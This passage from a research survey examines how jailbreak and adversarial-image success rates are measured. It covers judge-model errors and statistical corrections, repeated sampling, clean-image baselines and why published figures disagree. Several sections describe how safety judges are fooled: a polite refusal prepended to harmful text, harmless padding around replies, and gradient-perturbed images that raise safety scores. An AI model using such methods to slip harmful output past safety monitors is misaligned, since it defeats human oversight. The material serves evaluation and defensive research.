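| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 87.5% |

The reported rate ranges from 3 to 53 per cent for the same replies. But the three chat models are small by current standards, and Gao didn't tune the instructions given to them, so the larger models used in most recent studies may not have such low recall.

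For the last column, Gao took harmful replies that each judge had correctly flagged and added a polite refusal at the start, leaving the rest unchanged. Many of the chat models' verdicts flipped to "No". The classifier resisted this, but a gradient-based attack on its weights flipped 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the replies whose verdicts had flipped and, after resolving five disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful.

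This weakness could affect tests with altered images, because some models begin with a refusal or warning and then comply. A judge that relies on the opening sentence would make these attacks look weaker than they are.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety classifiers on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies. They then had a language model rewrite the replies as stories, and a human annotator confirmed that this did not change the labels. In another test, they added harmless text before and after each original reply.

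| Judge | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Missed, as stories | Missed, with harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the best judge on the original replies but missed every harmful one once harmless text was added. The HarmBench classifier withstood that test, but it missed 94 per cent of harmful replies when a much longer harmless passage was added at the end.

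These results suggest that the choice of replies explains much of the disagreement between audits. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 90 per cent in Gao's audit, 83 per cent here, and as low as 45 per cent in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. LLaMA Guard 3 scored 92 per cent here but was among the judges that did poorly on the flagged replies. WildGuard's good result did not carry over to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), where it classified many replies that people called refusals as compliance.

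In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a program that runs many attacks on a language model and reports a success rate for each. They scored about 23,000 replies both with Garak's default rules, most of which match text patterns, and with the model Grok-4.1. The two sets of scores differed for more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and for more than half of replies in six.

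GPT-5.2 was used as a reference to estimate whether Grok-4.1 or the default rules were right. Grok-4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 89 per cent of the time, and the default rules agreed with it 72 per cent of the time. In one category, the default rule agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 2 per cent of replies, so reversing its verdicts would have produced almost complete agreement.

These accuracies come from comparing models with another model. The first author also labelled 200 replies, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 93 per cent of those labels, with 10 false alarms and 4 misses. One person's labels for 200 replies are weak evidence about all 23,000, but the disagreement between the two methods doesn't depend on those labels.

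### From judge errors to the reported success rate

Precision and recall together determine how far a reported success rate is from the true one. The replies that are harmful and that the judge also flags are a share of all replies, and there are two ways to calculate that share. It is the reported rate times the precision, and also the true rate times the recall. Setting the two equal gives

$$\text{reported rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

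If the true success rate is 40 per cent and the judge has a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, the measured rate would be 0.40 × 0.974 ÷ 0.835, or 46.7 per cent. It would be 32.0 per cent with Phi-3.5-mini's precision and recall, 7.4 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B's and 2.7 per cent with Qwen2.5-3B's.

The formula corrects a reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision and dividing by its recall. Omitting the division makes little difference for the HarmBench classifier, because its recall is close to 1. For Phi-3.5-mini on Gao's replies, multiplying the reported 36 per cent by precision alone gives 29 per cent, which is further from the true 45 per cent than the uncorrected figure. Gao makes the same point about judges with low recall.

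#### Why precision changes with the true rate

The calculation for 40 per cent also assumes that the judge's precision is the same as in Gao's measurement, where 45 per cent of the replies were harmful. Precision changes with that share. If an attack rarely works, most replies are harmless, so false alarms can outnumber real successes even when the false-alarm rate is low.

Two other measures avoid this problem. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. Each uses only one class of replies, so a change in the mix doesn't affect it. With sensitivity $q_1$, specificity $q_0$ and true rate θ, the reported rate is

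$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Gao's figures imply a specificity of about 0.84 for the HarmBench classifier. The table shows the rate the classifier would give at different true rates if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

| True rate | Reported rate | Precision | Reported rate × 0.835 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 0% | 13% |
| 5% | 20% | 24% | 17% |
| 10% | 24% | 40% | 20% |
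| 40% | 49% | 80% | 41% |
| 80% | 81% | 96% | 68% |

A defence that stopped every attack would still appear to fail 16 per cent of the time. Multiplying by the precision Gao measured works well at 40 per cent, which is close to the rate in Gao's measurement, but it overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones.

The same effect may help explain StrongREJECT's low precision. If only 1 in 100 replies is harmful, a judge that flags every harmful one and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the rest has a precision of 25 per cent. An attack that makes 10,000 attempts on each request can easily produce such a mix.

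### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Solving the last formula for the true rate gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the HarmBench classifier gives a rate of 48.5 per cent, the corrected rate is (0.485 + 0.84 − 1) ÷ (0.84 + 0.974 − 1), or 40 per cent.

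The denominator is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A small *J* makes the correction unstable, because any error in the reported rate is divided by it. On Gao's data, *J* is about 0.81 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-3B. An error of one percentage point in Qwen2.5-3B's reported rate would shift the corrected rate by about 19 points.

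Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from human labels. With *n* judged replies, $m_1$ labelled examples that are truly harmful and $m_0$ that are harmless, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

The last two terms don't shrink when the judge scores more replies. For example, if sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7, the reported rate is 50 per cent and there are 100 human labels of each kind, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 21 points wide even with unlimited judged replies.

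The formula can give impossible results when there are very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled examples as on the replies under test. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judge's accuracy changed with both the attack and the model, which suggests that this assumption often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing one set of labels between two models can even reverse the comparison between them.

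Suppose a defence lowers the true success rate from 30 to 20 per cent. The judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 on the original model's replies, but the defended model gives more confused replies, and the judge's specificity on these falls to 0.7.

| | True rate | Reported rate | Corrected with the original model's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Defended model | 20% | 42% | 40% |

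The defence works, but the corrected figures make the model look less safe with it. Fiedler found this kind of reversal in real data when comparing two models' accuracy on exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before trusting a comparison.

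### Judging against a known answer

When a question has one correct answer, judges can do much better. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that alters an image by up to 8/255 to change a model's confidence without changing its answer. To determine which answers were correct, they used a judge that could see the image. The judge agreed with people on 99.0 per cent of 300 answers, which the people labelled without seeing the judge's decisions.

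The questions came from GQA, VQAv2 and POPE, three benchmarks with known answers. POPE's questions are only about whether an object is present, so the answers are yes or no. If the reference answer is "red", a judge has to decide whether "crimson" is close enough, but it doesn't have to decide how much a set of instructions would help someone commit a crime. People are also more likely to agree on the colour of a truck than on whether a response is an indirect refusal or partial compliance.

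Agreement was also high because the attack didn't change any answers, so the judge never scored text distorted by an attack. The 99 per cent agreement therefore doesn't show how well the judge would score the strange replies that an attack on the answer itself can produce.

Captions fall between these two tasks. An evaluator can check "a truck by a bridge" against the photograph, but still has to decide how to score captions that are incomplete or partly wrong.

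Geng and colleagues' judge of harmful replies disagreed with people about 12 per cent of the time, which is more than the gap between many competing attacks.

### Attacks on judges that see the image

A judge that sees the altered image can be vulnerable to the alteration. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that rate the quality or safety of an image. Its attack, MGSIA, makes the judge more likely to answer "Yes" when asked whether the image shows a harmless scene. It also moves the judge's internal representation of the image towards those of high-scoring images. The attack used 100 steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

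The table gives average safety scores out of 100 for 750 unsafe images. The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the attacker has access to its weights. A higher score means the judge rated the image as safer.

| Scoring method | Unaltered | Random noise | MGSIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several yes-or-no questions, averaged | 32.1 | 29.5 | 60.2 |
| One yes-or-no question | 46.5 | 45.0 | 86.2 |
| Separate check of each safety rule | 81.8 | 82.1 | 98.7 |
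| Short request for a rating | 27.9 | 33.1 | 83.3 |
| Rating against a detailed policy | 11.2 | 11.3 | 54.9 |

Random noise changed the scores far less, so the large increases come from the attack. LLaVA-1.5-7B also gave higher scores, but its score with the short request for a rating rose only from 78.1 to 80.3.

The attack transferred weakly to commercial models. On GPT-5, images made with Qwen2.5-VL raised quality scores by 0.02 to 0.70 points out of 100. Such small changes would rarely affect a decision, though Wang and colleagues describe the result as successful deception. They didn't report GPT-5's safety ratings in that test.

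These judges rate images, whereas the judges in most robustness tests rate replies. In a robustness test, the attacked model and the judge may make the same mistake. If a perturbation makes both identify a truck as an elephant, the judge will accept "an elephant by a bridge" as correct, and the evaluator will miss a successful attack. This is more likely if the two models have similar image encoders.

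An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving the judge the unaltered photograph, which is always available in a controlled test. A moderation system that judges uploads as they arrive can't do this because it doesn't have the unaltered photograph.

### Remedies and their measured gains

Replacing simple text rules with a model judge produced one of the largest gains in agreement with the reference labels. In the audit of Garak, agreement rose from 72 to 89 per cent. Erez and colleagues reached 89.9 per cent by replacing the rules in only 17 categories, because a few of the old rules worked better than the judge.

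A majority vote of GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok-4.1 matched the reference labels 88.1 per cent of the time, compared with 89.3 per cent for Grok-4.1 alone. A majority vote can be less accurate than its best judge because the two weaker judges can outvote that judge when it is right.

Rewriting a judge's instructions may not change how it judges safety. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their existing tendencies. An evaluator who writes a new definition should therefore check that the judge applies it.

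Another approach is to drop requests that are hard to judge. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues ranked their 100 requests by how accurately the judges scored the replies and kept the best 41 as a benchmark called ReliableBench. The judges' average accuracy on difficult replies rose to 70 per cent from 57 or 53 per cent (the paper gives both figures). Some of the gain is probably luck, because there were at most 66 labelled replies per request on average, and choosing the highest-scoring requests would raise average accuracy by a few points even if all were equally hard to judge. Testing the judges on new replies to the same 41 requests would show how much of the gain remains.

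They also recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first, since a single flag is weak evidence that the attack worked. They released 971 replies that most judges mislabel, which developers can use to test new judges.

The correction based on sensitivity and specificity has the best evidence for removing bias, but that evidence comes from a different task. Lee and colleagues used a judge to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true rate 95 to 99 per cent of the time. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would be too wide to distinguish most competing attacks.

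Researchers who label replies to correct a judge could instead use those labels to estimate the success rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the precision of the two methods with the same number of labels. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 per cent for the corrected judge to give the more precise estimate, and even then it does so only for true rates near the middle of the range. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, so a random sample of human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate.

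## Experiments that repeat the same attack

Even with a perfect judge, an attack's success rate can vary between runs. Researchers have measured this variation mainly with text-only jailbreaks, so it may be larger or smaller for altered images. In image studies, a model can also change its answer without any attack, and researchers who don't account for this will wrongly attribute the change to the attack.

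### Sources of variation

The most obvious source is sampling. A model gives every candidate token *j* a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities using a temperature *T*:

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Suppose "truck" and "bus" are the only candidates, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 2 they are 55 and 45 per cent, and at 0.5 they are 69 and 31. At temperature 0, the model always picks "truck", which is called greedy decoding.

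Building the attack also involves chance. Projected gradient descent usually starts from a random perturbation, and Best-of-N makes random changes to the text. A judge that samples its verdicts can also label the same reply harmful on one run and harmless on the next.

Hosted models add variation that outsiders can't control. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless text prompts ten times each to two of Anthropic's models at temperature 0. The replies matched exactly 98.5 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company can also update a model or its filters without announcing it, so a repeated test may measure a different system. Resending a fixed set of clean and attacked images at intervals would help reveal such updates.

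### From one attempt to many

Let $p_i$ be the probability that one attempt on image *i* succeeds. The average of $p_i$ over all images is the expected share of bad replies. Single-attempt success, measured with one sampled reply per image, estimates the same average with more noise than sampling several replies per image. Success in any of *n* attempts is a different quantity, because one bad reply is enough to count the attack on that image as successful.

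If the expected share of bad replies to an attack is 50 per cent, the attack has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts and a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten. The share measures the risk to someone who asks once, while the any-of-*n* rate measures what an attacker can achieve by trying again.

The formula for any-of-*n* success comes from the chance of failing every time. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and

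$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^n$$

This requires the attempts to be independent and to have the same *p*. If some images are more vulnerable than others, attempts on the same image are correlated across the dataset, because a failure suggests that the image is hard to attack and that the next attempt will probably fail too. The table shows three sets of 100 images, each with an average single-attempt success rate of 1 per cent.

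| Attempts per image | Every image has *p* = 1% | Ten images have *p* = 10%, the rest 0 | One image always fails the user, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 1% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 10.0% | 1% |

Applying the formula to the average *p* gives the first column whichever set is real. This estimate never underestimates the expected result for a mixed set, because the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ flattens as *p* rises, so easy images gain less from extra attempts than the average suggests. Reusing one perturbation further correlates the replies, since they all depend on how good that perturbation is.

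Data in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) show how large the error can be. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to text-only models, without any attack, and drew up to 1,000 replies to each request at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests with at least one reply that the judge rated harmful, with the formula's prediction in brackets.

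| Model | 1 reply | 10 replies | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 16% (52%) | 35% (over 99%) | 51% (over 99%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% (72%) | 56% (over 99%) | 71% (over 99%) |
| Llama 3 8B with a defence called Circuit Breakers | 1% | 3% (10%) | 3% (63%) | 13% (over 99%) |

### Predicting success at larger budgets

Applying the formula to each item separately avoids this error but introduces another. Suppose a request has a true *p* of 0.5 per cent. If 100 attempts all fail, which has a 61 per cent chance of happening, the evaluator would estimate *p* as zero and predict that no number of attempts will work. Yet with 1,000 attempts, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one would succeed.

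Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the values of *p* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large *n*, this gives

$$P(\text{at least one success})\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

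where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, the average *p* is 9 per cent. The simple formula predicts almost certain success in 100 attempts, and the Beta model about 74 per cent. A small α means that many items are very hard, so success rises slowly. (The paper's own commentary has this backwards.)

In tests on text-only jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, the method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the item-by-item formula.

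Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on the number of attempts allowed. With one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters succeeded less often than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaks, but they overtook it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes succeeded on 93 per cent of requests and ADV-LLM on 75 per cent.

### A comparison with 392 attempts on one side

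The 392 in the first table comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises. Huang and colleagues reported that Generation Exploitation, which varies a text model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to Llama 2, compared with 31 per cent for GCG. But for each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while GCG drew only one reply.

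Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request under each setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20 per cent under nearly all settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, some requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, and others worked less often.

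One team sampled 50 replies to each plain request, with no jailbreak, at temperature 2 and got a success rate of 83 per cent on Llama 2 7B. Another team tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts each, and the best reached 88 per cent on that model, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were harmless (one asked for tips on dating apps), which raises both figures. Even so, a new attack tested with 50 attempts needs a no-jailbreak control with the same number.

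### Sampling as part of the attack

Most gradient-based jailbreaks use nearly all their compute to improve the prompt and then generate one greedy reply. Beyer and colleagues made repeated sampling part of the attack. They ran five existing attacks on four text-only models, stored the prompts from every stage, and drew many replies at temperature 0.7. The table shows their results for GCG.

| Model | 1 reply | Any of 50 replies |
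|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting to comply | 6% | 37% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when each is judged on one reply, but less safe when each is judged on 50. Measured attack success rises with more replies partly because the judge's false positives accumulate, but the gap between one reply and 50 remained large after Beyer and colleagues adjusted for them.

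The number of replies matters much more here than whether the model samples them. Across all the experiments, attacks succeeded in 16.4 per cent of single greedy replies and 14.1 per cent of single sampled replies, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sampling also takes less compute than improving the prompt. One GCG step takes about as much compute as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens. With total compute held fixed, shifting some of it from optimisation to sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points. The gain may be smaller for image attacks, because projected gradient descent needs only one gradient per step, while GCG tests hundreds of candidate prompts.

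More optimisation mostly made the models refuse less often. Among replies that weren't refusals, the harmful share barely changed for most models.

### Requiring success every time

Monteuuis and colleagues instead measured how many successes still counted as successes after repeated checks. They ran four text-only attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, Crescendo and TAP, which searches a tree of rewritten prompts) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each attack. Two versions of Llama Guard 3, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, judged the replies.

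Their metric, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), multiplies *k* verdicts, each 1 for harmful or 0 for safe:

$$\text{CAS}(r,k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

A prompt counts only if all *k* verdicts are harmful. CAS-eval applies this rule when scoring a finished attack, while CAS-gen applies it during the attack's construction and keeps a prompt only if it passes *k* tests in a row.

| Change | Effect on the success rate |
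|---|---|
| Require 10 harmful verdicts instead of 1 | falls by 12 to 24 points |
| Raise the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 | falls by 15 to 54 points |
| Change the attacked model's temperature when scoring | moves by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Change the random seed | moves by at most 20 points in most cases, and 50 in one |
| Keep only prompts that pass 10 tests while building the attack | rises by 12 to 30 points when scoring also requires 10 verdicts |

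The 54-point fall was for Crescendo, from 86 to 32 per cent when scoring required ten harmful verdicts instead of one. With the judge at temperature 0, this change made no difference. The fall in the first row therefore comes entirely from the judge giving different verdicts on the same reply, and does not measure how often the model would give another harmful reply.

Monteuuis and colleagues go too far in calling single-verdict success rates inflated. If a judge flags a borderline reply half the time, single verdicts give the right average of 50 per cent. The ten-verdict rule gives 0.1 per cent because it is stricter, counting a success only when all ten verdicts flag the reply. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 is simpler and makes its verdicts repeatable, though not necessarily correct.

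The effect sizes are also uncertain. The paper's confidence intervals are calculated for 1,000 prompts, but its discussion of seeds describes a set of 10. With 10 prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points. PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N, in these tests.

### The missing control for clean images

A disruption rate needs a baseline, which is how often the reply to a clean image would count as changed without any attack. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of clean replies, which provides this baseline. The next table uses their captioning results at a similarity threshold of 0.7 for the older attack they compared with their own.

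If clean captions change at a rate *f*, and the attack disrupts a share *a* of captions regardless of those chance changes, the observed rate is *d* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f*. Solving for *a* gives

$$a=\frac{d-f}{1-f}$$

| Model | Changed, no attack (*f*) | Changed, attacked (*d*) | Difference | Estimated disruption (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.2% | 33.1% | 23.9 points | 26% |
| LLaVA | 7.6% | 74.9% | 67.3 points | 73% |
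| InstructBLIP | 6.9% | 42.9% | 36.0 points | 39% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.0% | 47.1% | 12.1 points | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.8% | 92.4% | 67.6 points | 90% |

The attack seems to disrupt MiniGPT-4 more than InstructBLIP or LLaVA-1.5 before subtraction, but MiniGPT-4 is the least affected of the five models afterwards. Plain subtraction is easier to report, but it understates the attack's effect when *f* is high, because some captions that the attack disrupted would have changed anyway.

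The floor should be measured under the same conditions as the attack. When Kim and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence, they compressed the attacked images but compared them with the earlier figures for uncompressed clean images. After compression, MiniGPT-4's captions changed 40.6 per cent of the time under the older attack, 5.6 points above the floor. Compressing the clean images as well would show how much of that gap comes from compression alone.

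### Greedy decoding and harmless pixel changes

Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but small changes in the image can still change the answer. If a model gives "truck" a probability of 41 per cent and "lorry" 40 per cent, slight noise in the image can reverse their order, and greedy decoding will then choose "lorry". The same sensitivity makes the disruption rates in *VisInject* harder to interpret.

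*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traced where replies diverged in two open vision-language models. In one case, a slight change in exposure made a model write "another task" instead of "a new task" and then choose a different action for a robot. The top two tokens were less than 30 percentage points apart in probability at 93 per cent of the points where two replies diverged, compared with only 12 per cent of other tokens.

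Slight changes in exposure also altered GPT-5.5's final answers to physics questions 9.6 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8's 21.7 per cent of the time. Both models answered more than 90 per cent of the original questions correctly, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee stable answers.

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested models with sampling turned off. It shifted each image sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the pixels pushed off one edge around to the other, and checked whether the short answer changed.

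| Model | Shifted images with a changed answer | Originals with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |

The answers are short and come from a small set, so harmless rewording of a long caption can't explain these changes. The changes are also correlated again. If Qwen's were independent, eight shifts that each changed 6 per cent of answers would affect about 39 per cent of originals, rather than the observed 17 per cent. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar figure on another set of questions, where shifts changed the answer at least once for 16 to 17 per cent of images.

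A sideways shift can change a pixel value by much more than 8/255, so these rates can't be the baseline for an attack with that budget. The right control changes each pixel value by a random amount, up to 8/255 in either direction, and uses the same prompt, decoding, scoring rule and number of attempts as the attack. If random noise changes 5 per cent of replies in one try, ten independent tries would change at least one reply for about 40 per cent of images, so an attack that gets ten tries has to exceed that rate.

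## Why published figures differ and when they can be compared

In 2026, two papers ran M-Attack on Gemini 3.8 Flash with a budget of 16/255. The M-Attack-V2 paper reported a success rate of 88 per cent. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, which introduces the SAGA attack, reported 31 per cent. Both figures could be right, because the papers used different thresholds and judges, and compared the replies with different texts. Some of these choices change what the rate measures, and others only add error.

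### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of something nobody observes directly, as in a clinical trial. If 65 per cent of patients survive on a new drug and 40 per cent on the old one, doctors want to know what this implies for future patients. If the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new drug and three years for the old one, the comparison would be meaningless however many patients took part.

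For an attack, the unobserved quantity is the probability

$$\alpha=P_{g\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(r_g)=1\big]$$

Here *g* is one goal, such as making a photograph of a snail look like a child eating cake, and 𝒟 is the population of goals that the evaluator cares about. The reply to the attack is $r_g$, and *s* is the success criterion, applied without mistakes. The definition also needs rules for what the attacker may do. A published rate replaces the population with a list of *n* goals, and the perfect criterion with a judge *J*:

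$$\hat\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(r_i)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing two published rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two values of α are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate is a good estimate of its own α.

A comparison is incoherent if, for example, it sets one attack's best reply out of 392 against another attack's only reply. Papers can also use the same term for different measures. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one jailbreak works, and others for the success rate of the single best jailbreak. If three jailbreaks each work on a different one of three requests, the "Top-1" rate is 100 per cent under the first definition and 33 per cent under the second.

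A measurement can be invalid because of the requests it uses. One published test set has ten "harmful" requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break it in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Many of the requests only asked whether the model *could* do something.

The judge can also make a comparison invalid. Suppose two models each give harmful replies half the time, and a judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's replies correctly. On model A, it catches 76 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless ones, so it reports a harmful-reply rate of 46 per cent. On model B, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent, so it reports 60 per cent. The reported rates differ by 14 points, although the true rate and the judge's accuracy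 are the same for both models.

These examples come from text jailbreaks, but the same conditions apply to altered images. The perturbation budget is one of the rules for the attacker, so rates measured at 8/255 and 16/255 estimate different quantities, and testing more images does not make them comparable.

### Nine studies side by side

Three more papers from 2026 help to separate the two problems. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) introduce a transfer attack called IAU-FOA in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, and *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) introduces O-Attack. Both papers also rerun older attacks on 1,000 images. Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) publish a large set of ready-made jailbreaks in *PHANTOM*.

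In the table, "tries" is the number of attempts per item. The five rows from Li and colleagues through *One Attack to Fool Them All* give results for M-Attack.

| Study | Access and budget | Goal and criterion | Judge | Tries | Items | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (2023) | transfer, 16/255 | any mistake about the main object | people | 1 | 100 | GPT-4V | 45% |
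| Malik and colleagues (2025) | white-box, 4/255 | any wrong answer | formula and human answers | worst of several | 500 | LLaVA with FARE | 28.9% accuracy left |
| Liu and Lao (2026) | white-box first stage, 16/255 | target phrase or its theme | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 6,615 | four open models | 0.8% |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | transfer, 16/255 | similarity to target above 0.3 | GPT-4o | 1 | 100 | GPT-4o | 95% |
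| Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) | transfer, 16/255 | similarity to target above 0.3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 100 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% |
| The SAGA paper (2026) | transfer, 16/255 | similarity to target above 0.5 | gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 1,000 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% |
| Jia and colleagues (2026) | transfer, 16/255 | similarity to target of 0.5 or more | GPT-4o | 1 | 1,000 | GPT-5.4 | 22% |
| *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) | transfer, 16/255 | similarity to target above 0.5 | a language model | 1 | 1,000 | GPT-5.4 | 29% |
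| Gallivanone and colleagues (2026) | ready-made jailbreaks, no shared pixel budget | harmful reply | Abel-24-HarmClassifier | 1 | 1,100 per attack | GPT-5.4 | 16% to 79% |

Most pairs of rows differ in so many ways that we can't learn anything from the gap between their rates. For instance, GPT-4V's 45 per cent and GPT-4o's 95 per cent don't show that OpenAI's newer model was easier to attack.

The two rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash differ mostly because the papers measured different things. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the SAGA paper found that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised M-Attack's success from 36 to 54 per cent. A similar rise on Gemini 3.8 Flash would bring the 31 per cent to about 50, still nearly 40 points below the other rate. The SAGA paper compared each reply with a caption written by another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whereas the M-Attack-V2 paper used Gemini's own caption of the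 target image. Two captions by the same model probably share more wording, which would raise the similarity. The papers also used different judges, images and attack code.

The two rates for GPT-5.4 were measured in much more similar ways. Both papers used COCO images as targets, compared GPT-5.4's two captions with each other, and set almost the same threshold. The rates still differ by 7 points, more than the choice of images would normally produce, since the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. One known difference is that Jia and colleagues ran M-Attack with five surrogates instead of its original three.

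Published figures for *Chain of Attack* can agree closely when studies use the same criterion. Its success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 14.5 to 0.6 per cent once replies that missed the target no longer earned half credit. On LLaVA-1.6, a later version, Jia and colleagues measured 0.4 per cent for the attack and *One Attack to Fool Them All* measured 0.6 per cent. But *SGHA-Attack* (2026) finds *Chain of Attack*'s fooling rate comparable to those of other attacks, which is consistent with an attack that disrupts replies without controlling them.

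### The largest causes of disagreement

To find out how much each choice matters, we need tests that changed only that choice. The next table gives an example of a large effect for each one.

| What changed | Test | Rates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Chain of Attack or IAU-FOA, on GPT-5.5 | 0.2% and 69.6% | 69 |
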